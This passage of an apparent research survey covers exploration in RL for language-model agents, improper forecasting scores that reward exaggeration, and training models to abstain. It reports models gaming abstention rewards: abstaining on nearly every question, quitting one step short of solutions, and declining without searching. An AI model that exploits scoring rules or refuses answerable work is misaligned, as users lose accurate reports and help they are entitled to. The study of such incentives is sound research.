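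In Hao and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations alone brought the score to 16.8%, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised it only to 17.3%. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised lessons based on the model's own attempts brought it to 25.8%. A newer model with 1.7 billion parameters still collapsed to 0% when demonstrations were given only at the start, but it scored up to 23.3% with alternating training. The lessons also made the smaller model dependent on one format. In the unfamiliar format, it scored at most 12% with alternating training and 0% with demonstrations first.

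Too much imitation can reduce exploration. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that longer supervised training before GRPO led to more severe entropy collapse during GRPO. For right-or-wrong rewards, the paper gives the expected variance in reward within a group of attempts as s(1 − s)(g − 1)/g, where s is the success rate and g is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, this is 0.21 at a success rate of 60% but only 0.009 at 1%, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from.

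An entropy bonus can keep a poor action in use while the agent practises it. Adding β times the entropy to the reward changes the gradient to

p(1 − p)[r_L − r_A + β ln((1 − p)/p)].

When β = 0.05 and looking is still 0.1 worse than answering, p settles at about 12%. Once the skill has formed and looking is 0.3 better, p rises above 99%. But with β = 0.01, p would settle at about 1 in 22,000 before the skill formed, so the agent would hardly practise.

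Experiments on language models were similarly sensitive to the bonus's weight. Cui and colleagues' bonus had little effect at a weight of 0.001 and made entropy explode at 0.01. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other methods. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a plain bonus often led to incoherent text. Kim and colleagues avoided this by applying the bonus only when average entropy fell below a target. But varied wording can keep that average up without preserving tool use, and their bonus did not preserve it. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) instead rewards unusual solution ideas. This kept entropy higher than GRPO did, but the reward still targets solutions rather than lookups.

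Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, trained an agent to search databases and summarise what it found. They warned that a constant reward for confident summaries could harm early exploration, so they also designed schedules that emphasised exploration first and increased the reward for confidence later.

*Branching rollouts* help an agent learn what to do after a lookup. In *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a search query, read the results and write a better query. The reward was half the quality of the first search plus the full quality of the second. They sampled four first queries and continued each in four ways, instead of sampling 16 independent attempts.

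The four continuations share a first search, so its score cancels when training compares them, and any difference comes from the second query. Averaging over the four also gives a less noisy estimate of the first query's value. Training with 16 independent attempts collapsed, but the branching version stayed stable.

However, branching does not bring back lookups that the agent has stopped making. When the chance of a lookup is p = 0.02, 16 independent attempts include at least one lookup 28% of the time, but four first moves include one only 8% of the time. Branching is therefore better suited to an agent that still looks things up fairly often but uses the results badly.

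Even an agent that always searches can settle too early on one way of searching. When Yuan and colleagues described a search engine to their model and let it work out how to write queries, the model improved quickly for 50 steps but settled on keywords, which suited that engine poorly. When told to write a passage resembling the document it was looking for, the model started more slowly but finished with a better score, 56.3 against 53.2 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, got past keywords without being told to and learned to use short statements, which worked well.

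## Forecasts scored while the question is still open

On a forecasting platform, people can have months to choose between answering now and finding out more. Anyone can post a probability that, say, a prime minister will leave office before a certain date, and can change it until the prime minister leaves or the date passes. If only the last forecast counted, the best strategy would be to wait until the answer was nearly certain. But a government preparing for a crisis needs early forecasts, and needs forecasters to revise them as news comes in.

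Many platforms therefore score each forecast for as long as it stands. The forecasting site Metaculus announced this change in *New scoring system* (2016), saying it wanted to reward people for being right early and for as long as possible, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". The drawback was that a last-minute forecast now had very little effect on the score.

A person's score can depend heavily on how the scoring rule treats the days before their first forecast. Suppose a question is open for ten days, and evidence as strong as the lookup in the running example becomes public after five. An honest forecaster expects a daily Brier penalty of 0.24 before the evidence and 0.09 after it, so forecasting on all ten days gives an average of 0.165. If the average starts only with the first forecast, someone who waits until day six gets a much better score of 0.09 while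 forecasting on half as many days.

*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to remove this advantage. Some researchers fill the missing days with the average score of everyone who did forecast, but a person can still gain by waiting while the others learn. Schuler and colleagues prefer to use the score of a 50% forecast, which is 0.25 a day. Waiting until day six then gives an average of 0.17, slightly worse than forecasting from the start.

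They also propose weights that rise towards the close, because forecasting gets easier as evidence accumulates and a late error therefore reflects worse on the forecaster. They tested this on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a geopolitical tournament. Short online training and teamwork seemed to improve forecasts under the usual Brier average, but not under the rising weights. The choice of weights can thus change a conclusion about what makes people forecast well. It also changes what the platform rewards. If the weights rise steadily from 1 to 10 over ten days, the first five days carry only 27% of the total, so forecasters have little incentive to give early warning.

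### Why the weights must not depend on the outcome

Fixed weights keep an average of Brier scores proper, as in the earlier example with two forecasts. Weights that depend on what happens do not. Let a forecaster believe p and state q, and let the penalty count a times if the event happens and b times if it does not. The expected penalty is

ap(1 − q)² + b(1 − p)q²,

which is lowest at

q = ap / [ap + b(1 − p)].

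For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the best report equals p only when a = b. Its odds are the honest odds multiplied by a/b. The same formula holds for every strictly proper rule, because unequal weights affect the forecaster's choice in the same way as a change in belief.

Metaculus once used such a weight. It gave 50% more points on questions that resolved after their closing date, but dropped this bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022. Suppose a question would resolve early if the event happened, but only after the closing date if it didn't. Then a = 1 and b = 1.5, and a forecaster who thought the event 60% likely would have maximized their expected score by reporting 50%.

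Philosophers have met the same difficulty in measuring the accuracy of beliefs. Levinstein claimed that no strictly proper rule of a certain standard kind lets accuracy matter more in some possible worlds than in others. Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, argues in response that a theory which judges beliefs by their accuracy can still allow for such differences.

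### How early closing rewards exaggeration

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined Good Judgment Open, a public site from which the company Good Judgment recruits its "superforecasters". The site averaged a person's Brier scores over the time a question was open, so when an event closed a question early, the score covered only the few days before the event.

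In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question closes at one year. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the other fifty. If the event happens, the early report makes up the whole score, so the penalty is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, the early report covers only 2 of 52 weeks, and the penalty is (2/52)q². The expected penalty is

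0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²,

and the best early report is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%.

| Early report | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.810 | 0.0004 | 0.081 |
| 74% | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.038 | 0.035 |

Even a claim of certainty scores better on average than the truth. In general, if the true probability is t and the early stretch is a fraction i of the full period, the best report is

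t / [t + (1 − t)i].

The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, a forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting about 88%.

In the running example, this scoring method, like Neyman's bad rule, discourages honesty but not the lookup. Suppose A will happen exactly halfway through the question or not at all. The agent believes A is 60% likely, but by the formula it should report 75%, which lowers its expected penalty from 0.168 to 0.15. If it can make the lookup at the start, doing so lowers the penalty further, to about 0.06.

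The rising weights that Schuler and colleagues recommend would make the problem worse if a platform divided by the total weight of the days a question was actually open. If the weights grew by one each day, the best early report in the two-week example would be about 99% instead of 74%.

Sempere and Lawsen propose dividing by the full scheduled period even if the question resolves early, with the days after resolution adding nothing. The two-week report then counts for 2/52 of the score in both cases, and 10% is again the best answer. But a perfect Brier penalty is zero, so people could get a perfect score by not forecasting at all. To prevent this, the platform should also measure each forecast against a benchmark, such as the crowd's forecast.

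Metaculus already worked this way, scoring the time after an early resolution as zero, which caused some confusion. Its *Scores FAQ* has an entry for people who were right but got a small score. The example is whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve early only if someone does. Without the zeros, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and moving lower later.

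Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw. It had raised the problem during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, but the other participants voted against correcting it. Its private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for the public site, also replied to the paper online, under the name BenRoesch. He defended the site's relative scores, which reward early accuracy by letting people collect points for each day they beat the crowd. He added that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem than gaps in the incentives. He did not address early closing in his comments.

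It is unclear how much the flaw distorted real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early probabilities looked too high, but a single question is weak evidence. They doubt that anyone distorted forecasts deliberately. Forecasters whose habits suited the rule could have risen in the rankings, or others could have learned from their scores to start with high probabilities.

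The flaw may also have affected research on combining forecasts. Good Judgment's winning method in the IARPA tournament pushed the crowd's average towards 0% or 100%, and an improper score can reward this even when it makes the forecast less accurate. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small. In their examples, exaggeration improved scores by roughly 10%, much less than the superforecasters' reported lead over rival teams.

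### Impatience has the same effect

Dividing by the full period corrects the platform's weights, but forecasters may still care more about a score they will receive soon. On one site, a forecaster in the top 1% commented on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against certain technology firms. A forecast of "yes" could earn points at any time, but a forecast of "no" would probably take five years to earn any, and by then, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

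*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that a preference for earlier payment makes a proper score improper. In its example, Alice has won the first match of a best-of-three series against Bob, and a forecaster must state the probability that she wins the series. The forecaster is paid according to the Brier score as soon as the result is known. Alice can win the series in the second match, but Bob can't win it until the third, so the forecaster is paid early only if Alice wins.

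Let P be the probability that she wins the series and P₂ the probability that she does so in the second match. If a payment after the second match is worth 1 + r times the same payment after the third, the best report is

(P + rP₂) / (1 + rP₂).

With evenly matched players, P₂ is 50% and P is 75%. If r is 10%, the forecaster should report 0.80/1.05, or about 76.2%. If the question is about Bob instead, the forecaster should report 23.8%, though Bob's true chance is 25%. The bias is upward for an event that can come true before anyone can rule it out, and downward for its opposite. If the event could either come true or be ruled out early, the bias may go in either direction.

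Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of when something will happen. The forecaster gives a probability G(t) that the event will have happened by each time t. The score extends the Brier score by adding up, over time, the squared gap between G(t) and the truth, which is 0 before the event and 1 after it. If the forecaster believes F(t), and a payment at time T is worth e^(−rT) today, the best report is

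G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)].

The forecaster would calculate this report by multiplying the probability of each date by today's value of a payment on that date, then rescaling the results to add up to one. G(t) is never below F(t), so the reported chance that the event happens by a given date is always at least as high as the forecaster believes. If an event is equally likely at any time in the coming year and r is 0.1 a year, the reported chance for the first six months rises only from 50% to 51.2%. If r is 1, it rises to 62%.

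They then looked for this bias in 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. They sorted the questions by hand and compared 775 with a fixed resolution date, such as an election, with 798 on events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as a president dissolving parliament. They left out questions that could still have been open when they collected the data, because the sample would otherwise have included events that came early and missed those still to come.

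The main comparison covered 202 people who had forecast at least 40 questions of each type. For each person, Hoga and Lehmann compared stated probabilities with how often the events happened, weighting the forecasts so that both types of question covered similar topics. The table shows their fitted model's average forecast for events with the same true frequency.

| How often the events happened | Forecast, fixed date | Forecast, any time before a deadline |
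|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The bias is clear and consistent across forecasters, but impatience is probably not its only cause. By the odds formula, impatience alone would raise a forecast from 70.4% to 79.1% only if forecasters valued a payment made when the event happens about 1.6 times as much as one made at the deadline. Half of the forecasts covered 118 days or less, so the forecasters would have had to be extremely impatient.

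People may simply overestimate the chance of sudden change, or lower their forecasts too slowly as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. Hoga and Lehmann argue against these explanations because, in a small set of questions with the opposite wording, forecasts were too low instead of too high. But overestimating change would also produce that pattern, since someone who overestimates the chance that a leader will fall also underestimates the chance that the leader will stay.

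Metaculus' old bonus could help test whether scoring causes the bias. The bonus rewarded lower forecasts on many of these questions, so if scoring is the cause, the bias should be larger on questions that closed after the bonus ended. Hoga and Lehmann recommend a controlled experiment, which could be a stronger test if it paid some forecasters when a question resolves and others on a fixed date.

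Of the remedies they consider, they prefer a fixed payment date. A platform would ask whether an event will happen by 1 January and pay everyone on that date, even if the answer was known the previous March. This works poorly for distant events, because few people care about a payment in twenty years. Raising later payments to offset the delay and correcting the forecasts afterwards both require knowing how impatient each person is. Removing the platform's rewards would also remove the incentive to be careful, and forecasters would still gain reputation from an early success.

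Another approach, proposed in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski et al.), is to score forecasts immediately against a suitable stand-in for the unknown outcome. In data from a large geopolitical tournament, the paper's proxy version of the quadratic score was competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. A poor stand-in would reward people for matching its errors.

### What Metaculus rewards now

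Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule. For a yes-or-no question, the *baseline score* is

100 × (1 + log₂ q),

where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The *peer score* instead compares a forecast's logarithmic score with those of everyone else on the question.

Metaculus normally averages either score over the whole scheduled period. A forecast stands until its owner changes it, and the time before the first forecast scores zero. In the site's example, someone makes no forecast on the first of five days, then forecasts 40%, 70%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

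In the running example, an honest 60% forecast has an expected baseline score of about 3, and the lookup raises this to about 53. As with any series of equally weighted answers, a later lookup adds less to the expected average. On a five-day question, a lookup at the start adds 50 points, but one at the start of the last day adds only 10.

A *spot score* counts only the forecast standing at one moment, by default when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. If that moment comes at the end of day three, the lookup earns 50 points if done any time before then and nothing if done afterwards. A spot score suits a decision with a known date, but it doesn't reward early warnings or later revisions.

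*Coverage* is the share of a question's lifetime during which a person had a forecast standing, whatever the forecast's quality. Under the tournament rules that Metaculus began to replace in March 2024, a person's share of the prize money was proportional to coverage multiplied by an exponential function of the total score. An early forecast could therefore be worth posting for the coverage alone, even if it only copied the crowd. Many tournaments hide the crowd's forecast at first to prevent such copying, and the hidden period can count for half of the coverage or more.

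Newer tournaments add up each person's peer scores and divide the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. People with negative totals get nothing. Someone with 20 points gets four times as much as someone with 10, which encourages people to forecast early and on every question. Squaring also rewards risk, because someone sure of 10 points could double their expected prize by taking an even chance of 0 or 20, as long as their score hardly affects the sum of everyone's squared totals. Metaculus describes the method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

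### Prizes and reputations

The temptation to gamble is stronger if only the top forecaster wins. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize, so that she has the best chance of winning when she reports honestly.

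A reputation can reward forecasters as a prize does, but its effect depends on what the audience admires. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters in a winner-take-all contest, who exaggerate their differences from one another, with forecasters who want to seem well informed to an audience that takes their reports at face value. The second group moves its forecasts towards what everyone already expected.

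Over time, concern for reputation can also discourage revision. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who wants to look like a quick learner. At first the manager overreacts to private information, because strong reactions suggest that the information is good. Later the manager changes course too little, because a large change would mean admitting that the earlier judgement was poor. An agent with the same motive might announce A at 90% when it believes 60%, then keep to A after the lookup favours B.

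*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) reports that the most accurate forecasters in a four-year geopolitical tournament made frequent, small updates, while less skilled forecasters more often repeated their first judgement or made rare, large changes. This doesn't show that a platform should pay people for updating. People who follow the news closely will have more reason to update and will also know more, and anyone could earn the payment by moving a forecast up and down without reading anything. Small steps are also wrong when the evidence is strong, as when the lookup moves the agent from 60% to 90%.

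### AI forecasters and dated questions

Developers can reward an AI forecaster without the wait that troubles human forecasters. A language model's training text ends at some date, so developers can ask it about later events whose outcomes they already know and score its answers immediately. This removes the delay that Hoga and Lehmann study, unless developers discount the reward for time.

The choice of questions can bring the same bias back. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 questions like Sempere and Lawsen's, each on an event with a 10% chance of happening at two weeks, and after six months collects the ones that have resolved. There will be about 100, all on events that happened. A model trained on these would learn to forecast near 100%, even under a proper score. The developer can avoid this by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, as Hoga and Lehmann do.

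Training on a single forecast per question also gives a model no direct practice at revising, and some of the best-known tests don't measure that skill. In four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of top human forecasters on Metaculus outscored a team of the best AI forecasters. Those contests used spot scores, which compare forecasts at one moment and can't show whether an AI forecaster would have responded well to the next week's news.

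In Laban and colleagues' experiments, models did worse when a task's details arrived over several messages than when they arrived together, which gives some reason for concern. But those tasks had fixed answers and no earlier probability to revise. A closer test would give a model dated news in order and score its forecast each day with fixed weights. It would compare the model with a fresh copy that had the same news but no record of the earlier forecasts. If the fresh copy scored better, the earlier forecasts would be hindering the model's revisions.

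## Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A developer can penalize errors during training, so that the model learns when to abstain even if nobody states the marking rule. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, answering has a higher average reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above L/(1 + L), the same threshold as in an open rubric. Some developers vary the reward for abstaining instead. If a right answer earns c, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, an answer with probability p of being right earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, which is more than a when p is above (a − w)/(c − w).

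The table applies three penalties to the running example, where the agent is 60% confident in A and a free lookup would raise its chance of being right to 90%.

| L | Confidence needed | Answer A now | Abstain | Look, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

When L is 9, even an answer given after the lookup earns no more than abstaining.

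### Warnings without training

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether a warning alone would make models abstain. They told 11 leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that "I don't know" scored 0 and that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

The models almost never abstained on school maths problems, whatever the penalty. None of them abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, though they got between 6% and 36% wrong. The penalty had more effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% with a 100-point penalty.

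In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3 called a problem about two salaries ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest answer, and then answered 99,076.92. The benchmark marked this wrong, but the figure is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a fair reading of the question. The example is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than it seems.

### Training at different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained models with the three-way reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained with a fixed penalty between 0 and 20.

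With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and hardly ever abstained. With L = 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, and the other 3% of its answers were wrong or unreadable. It abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With L = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to about 10%. The model trained with L = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

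The researchers repeated the experiment on competition maths with a 4-billion-parameter model, and on medical questions with the smaller model. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| L | Maths: right | wrong | abstained | Medicine: right | wrong | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 |
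| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | – | – | over 99 |

In maths, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 cut errors by another 2.5 points but also cut right answers by 19 points. The medical model had much less knowledge, so it stopped answering at much lower penalties.

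Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether the maths models abstained on the right problems by checking how often the model trained without a penalty solved them. It solved 88% of all problems but only 34% of those the L = 1 model declined, which suggests that the L = 1 model mostly abstained on the right ones. The no-penalty model solved 75% of the problems the L = 10 model declined, so the L = 10 model could probably have answered most of them correctly. Abstaining on them still scored better than answering, because each error lost ten points.

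A developer has to choose the penalty before training. The researchers also trained a single model with a different penalty stated in each prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models.

### Passing questions on

When a model abstains, the question can also go to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem to the L = 10 model first, then to the L = 5, 2, 1 and 0 models in turn until one answered. This method solved 90.0% of the problems, with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the L = 0 model solved 91.1%.

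The chain saves computation but brings back most of the errors, because the last model answers nearly everything. The chain's error rate was 10.0%, only slightly below the L = 0 model's 11.4%. Stopping before the last model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, which is hardly better than the L = 1 model alone. Passing questions on would help more if they ended up with a person or a stronger model.

### Choosing the reward for abstaining

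In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two models on medical questions with four options plus "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
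|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so neither model had anything to gain by abstaining when the reward for it was −0.5. Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with rewards for abstention, but the models' starting accuracy may matter more than their size. Before training, Granite would have averaged −0.06 per question by always answering, and Qwen 0.35. When the reward for abstaining was 0.3, Granite could therefore score higher by abstaining on every question, but Qwen could not. The study compared only two models, from different developers, on a test set of about 100 questions.

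On open-ended maths problems, Granite had the opposite trouble. It almost never abstained before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce, and it finished with 66% right, 34% wrong and none declined. The researchers then taught it to abstain before reinforcement learning, using examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". This version finished with 35% right and 26% wrong. It made fewer errors than the untrained model, which got 54% wrong, but compared with training on the reward alone, it lost 31 points of right answers to avoid 8 points of errors.

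### How a tiny credit can take over

Much smaller rewards can make search agents abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search Wikipedia, giving it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they added a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, the agent abstained on 99.9% of questions, though it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%. An agent that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples did not collapse in this way, even when the reward for abstaining was 0.8.

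The training algorithm may explain much of this. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose seven attempts at a question are wrong and one abstains. After the division, the abstention counts as +2.65 whether its credit was 0.05 or 0.75. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) proves that the size of the penalty for errors cancels out in the same way in any group without a right answer. So on every question the agent can't yet solve, even a tiny credit for abstaining pushes it towards abstaining as strongly as a large one would.

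In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of only 0.1 led search agents to abstain on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Without the division, the size of the penalty again controlled how often the agents abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, which may be why their penalties produced such an orderly series of models.

An agent that abstains on nearly everything rarely tries an answer, so it can't learn that its answers have improved. This is the same exploration collapse, except that the agent abstains instead of answering at once. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that this penalty can weaken along with the reward gradient.

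### Rewarding the missing detail

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for saying why it can't answer. One of its questions gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. On a question like this, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and naming the missing detail earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention −1.

Like the mixed training in *The Hallucination Tax*, this reward teaches a model to recognise faulty questions, not to admit doubt about sound ones. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving a question if it is sound, and would certainly name the missing detail if it is faulty. The model should then abstain only when it is at least 62% sure that the question is faulty.

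Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, first on examples and then with this reward. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 9% to 68%, and it correctly explained what was wrong in 55%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, and the share of those it wrongly declined rose from 19% to 20%. Showing the original model five worked examples in the prompt, without further training, raised its refusals of unanswerable questions to 59%.

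### Abstention as an early exit

A reward for abstaining can also discourage an agent from looking for evidence. Adding 3 to each reward in the L = 3 scheme and dividing by 4 gives 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, without changing which choice is best. The agent can get 0.75 by abstaining at once or an average of 0.9 by looking first, so looking adds 0.15, half of what it adds under right-or-wrong marking. If looking deducted 0.2 from the reward, the agent would look under right-or-wrong marking but abstain under this scheme.

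In this comparison, a right answer always earns one point more than a wrong one. With the original rewards of 1, 0 and −3, that gap is four points, and the lookup is worth 0.6. It would be worth 1.2 if the agent had to answer, so the option to abstain still halves its value. A larger gap can justify a lookup that takes time or effort, but credit for abstaining reduces the lookup's value.

The same applies to further reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain at any point in its reasoning for a fixed reward, which ends the attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues found signs of such early exits in their puzzle models. In one case, the L = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the L = 0 model but gave up one step before the solution. In 59% of the 44 abstentions they read, the model cited time or effort. That wording is weak evidence because the models were prompted to say "I don't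 know" if they couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens.

The L = 1 model could solve many of the puzzles it abstained on when asked again. When the researchers gave it each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it answered instead of abstaining, the share it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Yang and colleagues tested search agents on a Wikipedia collection to which they had added false claims, leaving the page with the true answer in place. With one false claim, an agent trained on right-or-wrong rewards found the true page in 72% of attempts, and an agent trained with a penalty for errors found it in 65%. With eight paraphrased copies of the claim, the figures were 31% and 22%. One would expect this gap if the penalty made agents stop searching sooner, but each agent's figures cover only the questions it had answered correctly without the false claims, so the two agents were compared on different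 sets of questions.

### Withholding credit when evidence was within reach

One remedy is to reward an abstention only if the agent has already checked the evidence that is easy to get. In the rescaled example, abstaining without looking would then earn 0 instead of 0.75. The agent's best alternative to looking would be to guess A for 0.6, so the lookup would regain its full value of 0.3. If the agent is still unsure after looking, it can abstain for 0.75.

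The rule backfires when the penalty for looking up evidence is large. If the penalty is 0.35, an agent earns 0.55 by looking, 0.6 by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so an agent that would have honestly abstained now guesses. The designer therefore has to know whether evidence was available for a small penalty.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from other attempts at the same question. Its search agents make eight attempts, and an abstention earns 0.5 only if none of the eight succeeds, since one success shows that the evidence was within reach. The researchers also mostly suspend this reward early in training, because otherwise an agent might abstain on all eight attempts without searching and be rewarded even though a search could have succeeded.

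The table compares this method, on a 3-billion-parameter model, with ordinary GRPO and with a fixed credit of 0.5 for every abstention.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no credit | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fixed credit | 30.6% | 16.3% | 53.1% |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| BAPO, credit never suspended | 37.8% | 27.0% | 35.2% |

Withholding the credit prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but it also lowered the confidence the agent needs before answering. If each attempt has probability p of being right and the other seven all give answers, abstaining earns 0.5(1 − p)⁷ on average. Answering earns p on average, so abstaining is better only when p is below about 15%, compared with 50% under the fixed credit.

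Liang and colleagues tested a simpler version by changing only the reward for abstaining on answerable questions. Lowering it from 0 to −1 reduced the share of these questions that the model wrongly declined from 36% to 20%, and raised accuracy from 46% to 57%. It also reduced correct refusals of unanswerable questions from 82% to 68%. Their model had nothing to look up, so the result is about needless abstention in general, not skipped evidence.

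Other methods reduce the credit gradually. *TIAR* (2026) lowers the reward for abstaining from 1 to −1 as the model's success rate on a question rises from 0 to 100%. Yang and colleagues delete the evidence for some questions, so they know when an abstention is right. In the examples used to prepare their agent, they kept only abstentions that followed at least three searches. Their agent found the correct page much more often, but they also rewarded it for reaching evidence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the abstention rule. A direct test would train two agents that differ only in whether they get credit for abstaining before a quick search.

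Such a test should also include questions that no search can answer, because more searching can lead a model to answer when it was right to say it didn't know. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the wiki for the video game Minecraft. Its 300 unanswerable questions are about additions to the game that are missing from the wiki pages the models could search. With one search, models correctly said they didn't know on 56% of these questions on average. When they could search up to twice more, this fell to 46%, while accuracy on the 700 answerable questions rose by less than one point. For example, after one search, GPT-OSS 120B rightly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

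### When training to abstain is a net gain

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1. The largest reported change was for Trust-Align 3B, which correctly abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. Failed searches explain little of this, because the search returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of those questions. All three models lay on or near the best trade-off that other models had reached between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions, so tuning did not improve on that trade-off.

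Giving up some right answers to avoid errors can still be a gain if errors are harmful enough. In the figures from Liu and colleagues, BAPO gives up only 0.3 percentage points of right answers to avoid 16.5 percentage points of errors. If a right answer earns one point, BAPO beats GRPO whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.02 points, and the fixed credit beats BAPO once the penalty is more than 0.64. Liu and colleagues prefer BAPO because their measure of reliability heavily penalizes frequent abstention, but a hospital might reasonably choose the model trained with the fixed credit, which declines half the questions.

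If a right answer and a justified refusal count equally, Abstain-R1 does better than a model trained the same way without unanswerable questions when more than about 14% of the questions are unanswerable. The other model answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, ten points more than Abstain-R1, but declined only 4% of unanswerable ones.

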